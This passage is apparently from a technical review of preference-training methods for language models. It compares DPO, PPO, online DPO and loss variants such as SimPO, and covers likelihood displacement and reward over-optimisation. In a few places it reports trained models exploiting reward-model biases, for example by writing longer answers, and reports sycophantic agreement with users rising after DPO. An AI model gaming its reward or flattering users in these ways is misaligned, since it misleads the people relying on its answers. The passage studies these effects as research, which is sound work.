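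A small calculation shows why the policy is the more complex object. Suppose there are four possible two-word responses, equally likely under the reference model. The two that start with "yes" have rewards of 1 and 3, and the two that start with "no" both have a reward of 2. A reward model only has to score finished responses. The policy has to choose the first word by considering everything that could follow. With $\beta$ at 1, the optimal probability of "yes" is:

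$$\frac{e^1 + e^3}{e^1 + e^3 + e^2 + e^2} = \frac{22.8}{37.6} = 0.607$$

Every token in a response of hundreds of tokens requires such a sum over an enormous number of continuations. DPO's implicit reward consists of token probabilities, so DPO has to learn the results of these sums directly from the preference pairs.

Several experiments support this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as reward models as large as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. Almost tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely helped, so the benefit doesn't seem to come just from having more samples.

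Swamy and colleagues also tested two tasks on which their theory predicts no advantage from online training. For two-word summaries, which are almost as easy to write as to judge, online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the other test, the reward was a summary's word overlap with a human-written one, so scoring summaries accurately would require enough information to reproduce the human summary. Online training did not improve results there, although a further pass of offline DPO helped a little. These results are good evidence for the explanation, but they come from one family of small models and one kind of task.

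### PPO against DPO in 2024

Two studies from 2024 compared the methods on a wider range of tasks. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and Code Llama 34B on two sets of programming problems. They also tested iterative DPO, which on SafeRLHF meant sampling responses from the latest model, labelling them with a reward model and running DPO again.

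| Method | Safe answers (%) | Helpfulness | APPS, introductory (%) | CodeContests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.1 | −2.12 | 38.6 | 15.2 |
| DPO | 95.8 | −2.86 | not given | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 99.9 | −2.96 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 99.5 | +1.69 | 44.4 | 22.4 |

The helpfulness scores are relative to an earlier public model. PPO has a clear lead, but the comparison is less even than it looks in the table. To reach 95.8 per cent safe answers with DPO, the experimenters removed all pairs in which both responses were safe, and these were the pairs labelled for helpfulness. With those pairs included, DPO scored +2.46 on helpfulness, but only 80.8 per cent of its answers were safe.

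The programming results provide little evidence about reward models, because PPO's reward came from running each program on test cases, but they are better evidence for sampling new answers. The DPO model that scored zero on CodeContests had trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset and wrote meaningless fragments of code, so its training had collapsed. PPO also needed careful tuning. With a batch size of 64 and without any of three refinements, it solved 18.0 per cent of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the SFT score.

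Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model based on Llama 2, and trained it with DPO and with PPO on the same labelled pairs from five datasets. Averaged over the datasets, PPO's overall score on 11 benchmarks was 0.7 points higher than DPO's. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in programming, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered more, since DPO's overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

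A better reward model did not help PPO much. When the reward model grew from 13 to 70 billion parameters, the gain from picking the best of 16 answers rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points, but PPO's overall score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. The larger reward model was more useful when Ivison and colleagues gave PPO extra prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The policy's accuracy on that test reached 62 per cent, compared with 46 per cent after SFT. The reward model let the developers train the model in a specific skill without collecting preference labels for the new prompts, which offline DPO would have required.

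The comparison also depends on the length of training. *Ultra-DPO* reports that on Anthropic's preference dataset, offline DPO kept getting better at ranking held-out pairs while its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. With RLHF, the reward and the win rate rose together throughout the range tested. But DPO had the higher win rate for a given KL divergence while both policies were close to the reference model.

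### Sampling new pairs for DPO

Supporters of DPO can reply that the problem is the fixed dataset, not the loss. The remedy is to keep sampling new pairs from the current policy, as in iterative DPO. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) made an early case for such a method, arguing that a dataset fixed in advance is unlikely to provide enough coverage for the strongest models.

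In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how new the samples have to be. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often they refreshed the model that writes the responses. Offline DPO never refreshed it, online DPO refreshed it after every update, and semi-online DPO after a fixed number of updates. They also trained the model with GRPO for comparison. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. For ordinary user requests, an eight-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses for all methods. GPT-4o judged the responses on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

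| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved just over half of online DPO's improvement in mathematics and about a quarter on AlpacaEval 2. Sampling new responses closed the whole gap between offline DPO and GRPO on these two tests and most of it on Arena-Hard. In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. The labels came from the same source in each case, so the improvement must come from the newer responses.

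This seems to contradict the programming results of Xu and colleagues, in which iterative DPO did worse than SFT. The way they built their pairs may explain the difference. They sampled five programs per problem from the base model, and when none was correct they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems, so their pairs contained only the model's own text.

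### Whether the judge is a reward model

Online DPO needs something to label the new pairs. In the chat experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, this was an ordinary reward model, the same one used for GRPO. Other developers prompt a general language model to rate each response, which also scores text that no person has judged. In both cases, training still depends on a reward model, even though the loss doesn't include one. Developers can avoid this only if people label every new batch or a program can check the answers.

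Online DPO also inherits the weaknesses of its reward model. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model only on user requests, its MATH500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0, and its answers grew longer because the reward model scored longer answers higher. *CroCo* (2026) found that online DPO with an external reward model left a nine-billion-parameter model within 0.2 points of its starting score on Danish tasks, while offline DPO raised the score by about 0.6. It attributes the difference to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases.

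The labeller's training also matters. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compared two labellers, each with about half a billion parameters, for training a three-billion-parameter model with online DPO. The model did much worse when a fine-tuned weak model labelled the pairs than when a dedicated reward model did. The weak model's labels were more useful offline, where the responses were like those it had trained on.

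The benefit of sampling new answers is clearer when the scores are reliable. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) used DPO to improve a model's predictions of one protein's structure, scoring each prediction by its similarity to a target. As the number of scored predictions rose from 100 to 1,000, online DPO improved to 0.708, where 1 is a perfect match, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57.

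Using an external judge also makes the comparison with offline DPO harder to interpret. Swamy and colleagues trained their reward model on the same human preferences as the offline policy, so it added no new information. A large language model used as a judge has been trained on vast amounts of other data, and its choices pass some of that knowledge to the policy, much as a teacher's grades do in on-policy distillation.

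### How developers combine the methods

Developers of open models often use both offline preferences and online training. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. *Olmo 3* reports that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT. The table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, which the developers first released after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and then trained further.

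| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

In the larger Olmo 3 model, as in the smaller one, DPO produced most of the gain in programming, and reinforcement learning produced all of the gain in instruction following. Unlike in the smaller model, most of the gain on AIME 2025 came from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also undid DPO's entire improvement on AlpacaEval 2. But according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO, and reinforcement learning did not bring it back down.

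*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a Swiss family of open models, describes a different order, with SFT first, then reinforcement learning, then DPO. In the last stage, the developers trained the 8-billion-parameter model with online DPO only. The model wrote 12 responses to each prompt, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model rated their helpfulness, and the highest- and lowest-rated responses formed a pair. The same method made the 70-billion-parameter model's answers short and brittle, so the developers first trained it on a fixed set of pairs, with responses from 24 other models, and then moved to online DPO.

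The preference stage raised the smaller model's average score from 49.3 to 54.8 and the larger one's from 55.3 to 61.2. On chat benchmarks the gains were 8.7 and 25.9 points. The smaller model then went through a short stage of on-policy self-distillation, in which a judge's written feedback helped it follow a charter of values.

These reports show that a sequence of methods works, but not that it is the best one. Comparing scores before and after DPO shows what that stage added to one model, but not what PPO or more SFT would have added with the same data and computation. Each stage also uses its own prompts and labels, so the gains of *Apertus 1.5* may come as much from the Qwen judge as from the DPO loss. Developers may also choose a method because their software supports it or because an alternative was too slow.

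A better test would start from one model and vary three things separately: whether the responses are old or new, who labels them, and whether the update uses DPO or reinforcement learning. The labellers should include a stronger outside judge and a reward model trained only on the original preference pairs. Each combination should be tuned separately on the same budget, and people who played no part in the training should judge the results. Repeating the test with broader data and longer tasks would help separate the two explanations. If coverage is the main problem, offline DPO should catch up once the data includes the kinds of responses that the policy goes on to write. If rewards are easier to learn than policies, much of the gap should remain even with better coverage, and Swamy and colleagues expect it to widen on tasks that require long-range planning.

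## Does the choice of preference loss matter?

New preference losses keep appearing, and the papers that introduce them usually report that they beat DPO and most of its successors. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from adjusting SimPO's margin separately for each pair. *ξ-DPO* (2026) replaces SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$ with a single setting that the developer can calculate from the data, and *LSC-DPO* (2026) tests its loss against ten earlier ones. Sceptics reply that a new loss often wins because its designers tuned it more carefully than its rivals, and that the differences would mostly disappear with equal tuning.

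### SimPO and its rivals

The 2024 SimPO experiments provide some of the strongest support for the claim of a better loss. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other losses on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, tuning each loss and reporting its best result. The "base" and "instruct" set-ups are those of the earlier Mistral tests, with a small reward model ranking the instruct models' own answers. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for SimPO and five of the other losses. R-DPO is DPO with a length penalty.

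| Loss | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama base | Llama instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO came first in all four set-ups, 3.6 to 4.8 points ahead of the next best loss. The only other loss that beat DPO on this measure in any set-up was R-DPO, by at most 2.3 points. Meng and colleagues remark that many variants of DPO have no advantage over the original. Their results support the claim that SimPO is a better loss than DPO, but count against the same claim for most of the other variants.

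ORPO's low scores are surprising. For a fair comparison, Meng and colleagues started it from the same SFT model as the other methods, which gave better results than starting from the base model. A later comparison suggests that something other than the starting model caused the low scores.

### What remains after equal tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, put eight losses through the same two stages, SFT followed by preference training. This meant changing ORPO, which normally combines the two. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the UltraFeedback dataset in several ways and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

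| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| ORPO in one stage, from the base model | 14.8 |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 |

ORPO matched DPO only when a separate SFT stage was added and its own SFT term was removed. Meng and colleagues kept that term, which may explain why their ORPO fell so far behind. Their SFT stage still helped, perhaps because it used a second dataset, whereas the SFT stage in the table reused the chosen responses from UltraFeedback.

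Gorbatovski and colleagues also multiplied ORPO's log-odds by a coefficient $\beta$, as DPO does with its implicit reward. Tuning $\beta$ added another 3.5 points for the same model in a set-up with more SFT data. They then compared all eight losses, trying at least six values of $\beta$ for each and, in most cases, several learning rates. On Arena-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter model had these win rates, with margins of error of about two points:

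| Losses that compare the two responses | Win rate (%) | Losses that treat each response separately | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.0 | APO-Zero | 17.3 |
| IPO | 19.1 | NCA | 15.1 |
| ORPO | 20.9 | Cal-DPO | 15.2 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | ASFT | 13.5 |

The pairwise losses, on the left, are hard to tell apart, but as a group they did better than the pointwise losses, on the right. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, this one gave the largest gap. The pattern recurred with Mistral 7B. It also appeared on mathematics, where no judge was involved. There, Qwen2.5 14B averaged 31.5 to 32.8 per cent over six tests with the pairwise losses and 30.8 to 31.0 with the pointwise ones, compared with 24.0 for SFT.

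The gap was unclear for a three-billion-parameter chat model and for Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics. On the easier task of summarising Reddit posts, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90 and 93 per cent.

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to how each kind of loss treats scores that are too high or too low for a whole prompt. Suppose a model scores the chosen response 3 and the rejected one 2. A pairwise loss, $-\log\sigma(3-2)$, is 0.313. ASFT's pointwise loss, $-\log\sigma(3)-\log\sigma(-2)$, is 2.18. If training lowers both scores by 2.5, the pairwise loss stays at 0.313 but ASFT's falls to 0.95, although the ranking hasn't improved. A pointwise loss therefore uses some of the model's capacity on shifts that don't help it separate good answers from bad ones. In simulations with tiny networks, pointwise losses did worse at intermediate network sizes for this reason, while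 the largest networks had enough capacity for both tasks.

KTO also treats responses separately, but it was not among the eight losses, and unlike the four pointwise ones it uses a moving reference point. The result is therefore only indirect evidence against KTO, and it doesn't apply to KTO's main use, learning from unpaired ratings.

### How much tuning can change the ranking

The best settings varied so much that comparing the losses at default values could have ranked them in almost any order. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' search, DPO's best $\beta$ was 0.003 for the Llama chat model and 0.1 for Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics. SimPO's best $\beta$ was 1 for the Llama model and 20 for the Qwen model, while its designers recommend 2.0 to 2.5. With some of the $\beta$ values that Liao and colleagues tried, DPO lowered Mistral 7B's score on MT-Bench, a chat test.

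*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tuning affects DPO alone. Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were trained with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, then rated on the Elo scale, which converts wins in paired comparisons into points. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were 295 points apart, so the best version would win 84.5 per cent of comparisons with the worst. The gain from DPO over SFT was only 176 points, equivalent to winning 73.3 per cent of comparisons. DPO with bad settings could therefore produce a worse model than SFT alone.

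Good settings did not transfer reliably to other model sizes or datasets. The best settings also depended on the test. For the same 4-billion-parameter model, the learning rate that gave the best chat scores was a fifth of the one that gave the best average on tests with fixed answers. The loss on held-out pairs was also a poor guide. At 0.6 billion parameters, choosing settings by this loss led to the worst ones for chat.

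A loss can still be worth choosing because it is easier to tune. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with DPO, SimPO and a version of DPO that divides by length. With the best settings for each method, a reward model scored SimPO's answer higher than DPO's 51.1 per cent of the time and lower 47.5 per cent of the time. DPO's share fell to 44.3 per cent when they compared the runs at the 75th percentile of each method, which are closer to what a developer might get from a short search. Length normalisation seems to have made good results easier to find without raising the best result by much.

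### Twenty variants of DPO

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) took the opposite approach and gave every loss fixed settings. Li trained Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct with DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each, and tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DPO averaged 49.8 per cent, while ORPO was the best at 53.9 per cent and SimPO the worst at 38.2 per cent.

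Testing 19 variants against DPO makes false positives likely. If none of them truly differed from DPO and the tests were independent, there would be a 62 per cent chance of at least one appearing significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Li therefore divided the threshold by 19, to 0.26 per cent. At that threshold, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

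This is weaker evidence for equality than it sounds. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points had a p-value of 1.3 per cent, which missed the stricter threshold. A test that cannot confirm a lead of that size cannot show that the true differences are negligible. A software fault also gave many of the repeated runs the same data order, and for 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended training at exactly the same value, so it is unclear how independent the runs were.

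SimPO's poor result may be due to its settings. Li used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5. With these values, SimPO's sigmoid reaches 0.5 only when the chosen response's average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected response's, which means its typical token is 148 times as likely as the rejected one's. With the values in the earlier worked example, the ratio only had to be 1.65.

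But SimPO scored highest at seven billion parameters with the same settings. The table shows scores under a strict rule, which requires the answer in a fixed format, and a lenient rule, which searches the response for the answer.

| Method | 1.5 billion, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
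| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under the strict rule, the ranking almost reverses between 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Under the lenient rule, SimPO drops to fourth place at 7 billion, so much of its lead under the strict rule came from formatting. The larger models also used LoRA, which may have affected the ranking, although a check at 3 billion parameters found little difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Whatever the cause, the ranking at 1.5 billion parameters is a poor guide to the ranking at 7 billion.

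Li estimates that model size changes the score by about 50 percentage points, the broad type of training by about 10, the choice between online and offline training by about 9, and the loss by about 1. The estimate for size mostly reflects pretraining, since the models at the two sizes already scored 31.2 and 75.8 per cent before this training. The estimate for the loss is hard to reconcile with the range among the 20 variants, though it may hold for losses similar to DPO. The estimates also apply only to the task the models were trained on. Five methods that differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K were within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a harder set of problems.

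### Whether the data matter more

If the best losses perform much alike, a developer might gain more from better data than from a different loss. Consistent with this, Ivison and colleagues found that DPO's overall score varied by almost ten points across datasets. Meng and colleagues likewise obtained significantly better models by ranking the same kind of answers with a stronger reward model.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, varied the data and the training method together. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B with SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO, using preferences from one domain, and tested them in another. The three tasks were:

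- summaries, from Reddit posts to news articles;
- helpful answers, from an engineering forum to a cooking forum;
- refusals, from cybercrime to violence.

In one condition, SFT used examples from both domains, but the preference data came only from the first. In another, a larger teacher model wrote answers for the new domain, and each preference pair had the teacher's answer as chosen and the dataset's human answer as rejected. The table shows how often a judge preferred Llama's news summaries to human ones.

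| Method | Preferences from Reddit (%) | Teacher-written news data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.3 | 83.4 |
| DPO | 68.5 | 78.5 |
| KTO | 55.4 | 83.0 |
| ORPO | 57.0 | 82.4 |
| GRPO | 60.7 | 80.2 |

The SFT row shows results without preference pairs. Changing the data raised the average by about 22 points, while the methods differed by at most 13 points in the first column and 5 in the second. With the teacher's data, plain SFT did as well as any preference loss.

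Most of the gain came from having data about news. With the original Reddit data, DPO's win rate on news was 58.1, and having the teacher write the Reddit summaries raised it only to 62.9. A tenth of the teacher's news data gave nearly the full effect. However, the training may have suited the test unusually well, because the pairs taught the model to prefer the teacher's style to human summaries, and the judge then compared the model's output with human summaries.

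The choice of method mattered more for safety, and good data did not make every method safe to use. After SFT on the teacher's data, Olmo gave safe answers to 95.6 per cent of prompts about violence. A further stage of training on the same data lowered this to 63.1 per cent with DPO but kept it above 95 per cent with KTO or ORPO. Without the teacher's data, training the base model directly gave 76.5 per cent with KTO and 58.1 per cent with DPO.

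Geng and colleagues, whose work on weak preference pairs appeared in the section on DPO, tested the effect of the data more cleanly by holding the loss fixed. They paired Llama 3.1 8B's own answers with those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained the 8B model with DPO. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3 when its own answers were the chosen ones, and fell to 63.2 when they were the rejected ones. The text was the same in both cases, so whether the model improved depended on which answers were labelled as chosen. In further experiments, the chosen answers only had to be roughly as good as the model's own. Beyond that, the size of the gap between chosen and rejected answers mattered most.

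These experiments used only DPO, so they cannot show that other losses would do equally well, but they show that the broad type of loss can matter a great deal. On pairs from weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.4 points higher with DPO than with SFT on the chosen answers. With Karouzos and colleagues' strong teacher, imitation worked just as well. The contrast between two answers seems to help most when the better one isn't good enough to copy.

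### How judges and length distort win rates

Most of these comparisons depend on a model's judgement, and such judges tend to favour long answers. CPO, a loss that combines a preference term with SFT, shows how much this can matter. In the SimPO experiments, CPO's answers were on average 50 per cent longer than SimPO's. These were the scores for Mistral instruct:

| Measure | DPO | CPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
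| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 24.9 | 28.8 | 34.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 26.8 | 23.8 | 32.1 |
| Arena-Hard, no correction | 16.3 | 22.6 | 21.0 |

CPO beats DPO by 3.9 points before correcting for length and loses by 3.0 after. On Arena-Hard, it even beats SimPO. Some of the extra length may be useful on Arena-Hard's technical questions, so correcting for length can also remove a real advantage. SimPO's success doesn't seem to depend on long answers, since Ahrabian and colleagues' best SimPO model gave answers 22.9 per cent shorter than DPO's.

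Small test sets make comparisons between losses noisy. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and Meng and colleagues suspect that small differences on it are due to chance. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a variant with a fixed margin won 52.2 per cent of comparisons with DPO on 224 prompts, with a 95 per cent interval from 45.8 to 58.7. Narrowing such an interval to one point either side would take about 9,600 prompts, and it would still not cover the variation between training runs.

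A second judge is only a partial safeguard, because two judges can share a bias. Mahadik and colleagues had a Qwen model and a Gemma model judge the same answers. The two judges' rankings of DPO's settings had correlations of at least 0.90 for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, but the judges disagreed at 0.6 billion.

A judge that sees one answer at a time also cannot detect that a model's answers have become alike. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama write 16 summaries of each article and measured how much they differed in meaning. With the Reddit data, the score was 0.46 after SFT, 0.24 after DPO and 0.32 after ORPO. With the teacher's data, the offline methods produced the highest win rates but the least varied summaries, scoring 0.07 or 0.08, while PPO scored 0.22 and GRPO 0.25. About 10 per cent of the summaries followed one template that began "The article discusses", compared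 with 10.5 per cent of the teacher's own and about 0.2 per cent of human summaries.

The judge's instructions also affected the win rates. On the cooking forum, the standard judge rewarded answers written in an engineer's style. When Karouzos and colleagues changed the instructions to penalise this style, the win rate of DPO trained only on engineering questions fell from 61.5 to 57.6 per cent, while that of DPO with the teacher's cooking data rose from 75.5 to 79.0 per cent.

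### What a decisive comparison would need

No comparison so far combines thorough tuning with enough repeated runs, large models and varied data. Much of the evidence comes from UltraFeedback, so a loss may look good because it suits that dataset. A decisive study would test each leading loss on several datasets at each of two or more model sizes, all with at least seven billion parameters. The datasets would include human labels, pairs of the model's own answers, and pairs of answers from stronger and weaker models. The study would give every loss the same tuning budget, search wide ranges of $\beta$ and the learning rate, and choose the settings on prompts kept out of the final test.

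The number of runs matters as much as the number of prompts. If repeated runs vary as much as Li's DPO runs did, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points, detecting a two-point difference takes about 20 runs per loss, and more after correcting for many comparisons. Chat responses should be judged by people who don't know which loss produced them, and results should be reported for responses of similar length. Tasks with checkable answers and a measure of diversity would reveal failures that the judges miss.

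Such a study should also report the best score each loss reaches after five, ten and fifty trials. If a loss leads after five trials but not after fifty, that would mean it is easier to tune, whereas a lead that persists would mean it trains a better model.

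## Which methods train stably, and how they fail

"Stable" has three meanings in work on preference training. A run is stable if it does not diverge, unlike a DPO run by Xu and colleagues that ended in meaningless fragments of code. A method is stable if its results don't depend heavily on the settings or the random seed. Training is also called stable if continuing it does not make the model worse. Training can be stable in one sense but not another. For example, DPO's loss can fall smoothly while the model's answers get worse.

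### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

For the worked pair from the section on DPO, with $\beta$ at 0.1, two very different policies have the same loss:

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −8 | −9 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen response rises | −6 | −10 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Both responses fall | −9 | −13 | 0.3 | 0.554 |

In the last row, the chosen response has 37 per cent of its original probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The missing probability goes to responses outside the pair, which the loss does not measure.

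Razin and colleagues trained models using DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers to see where the probability goes. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
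| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The first case is harmless because the model still answers yes. In the others, some of the probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning.

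A simplified example shows how this can happen. A language model computes a token's score by multiplying a vector for the context by a vector for the token. Suppose each vector is a single number, and the token's number measures how affirmative it is, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.2 for "Never". To favour "No" over "Never", DPO changes the context's number by the number for "No" minus the number for "Never", which is +0.2. If the token numbers stay fixed, the scores change by +0.2 for "Yes", −0.2 for "No" and −0.24 for "Never". The score for "No" rises by 0.04 relative to "Never", as intended, but falls by 0.4 relative to "Yes".

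The problem is worst when the two responses are similar, because their difference then contains little of what they have in common. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. If $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

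With $S_w = (2, 1)$, a rejected response with $S_l = (3, 1)$ scores 7 − 5 = 2, and one with $S_l = (-1, 2)$ scores 0 − 5 = −5. Across groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the chosen responses' log-probability always fell more when the score was higher, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall.

Displacement also occurred with IPO in these experiments. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a related pattern called squeezing, in which probability concentrates on outputs that were already likely.

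But a fall in the chosen response's probability is not always a fault. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) note that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, so its output resembles them. Any policy that moves away from the reference model must lower the average log-probability of the text that model generates. In the DPO section's example with three responses, even the optimal policy lowers this average by 0.229.

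### Safety training that reduced refusals

Displacement was harmful when Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same kind. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

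After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma 2B and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama 3 8B, with similar drops on unseen prompts. Training the models to make one refusal less likely than another had made them less likely to refuse at all. The drop was not a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness.

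The models wrote these pairs themselves, so sampling from the starting policy does not prevent displacement. The same thing happened when DPO used only pairs with two refusals, or only pairs with two non-refusals. Human-labelled responses from a varied set of models caused no such drop.

### Adding an SFT term or removing similar pairs

The most common remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss. With a weight of 0.1, this term adds 0.6 for the policy that raised the chosen response's log-probability to −6 and 0.9 for the policy that lowered it to −9. The total losses are 1.154 and 1.454, so training now favours the first policy.

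Another remedy is to remove pairs whose responses are too similar. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Both remedies prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs also worked, but keeping more brought the problem back. A developer would therefore need to discard at least 85 per cent of this dataset, though a dataset with more distinct responses should lose less.

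Researchers are still looking for better remedies. *ACPO* (2026) reports that when DPO trains models that process images and text, the chosen response's implicit reward rises and then falls. Its method keeps this reward steady and applies most of the training pressure to the rejected response. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) derives DPO's loss from a different divergence, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) looks for small changes to the model that make the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable.

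### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, a policy that optimises an imperfect reward model too far gets worse by people's standards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised a policy against the second model and tracked the policy's gold score.

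DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet the same pattern appears. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. As the policy moved away from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell. A formula from the earlier work on RLHF fitted the results well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

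Here $R$ is quality, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With illustrative values of $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the peak is at $d = 7.4$, a KL divergence of about 55.

With weak regularisation, most runs of the largest model peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. IPO drifted less than DPO, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward reliably predicted the win rate, so a developer has to evaluate sampled answers to know when to stop training.

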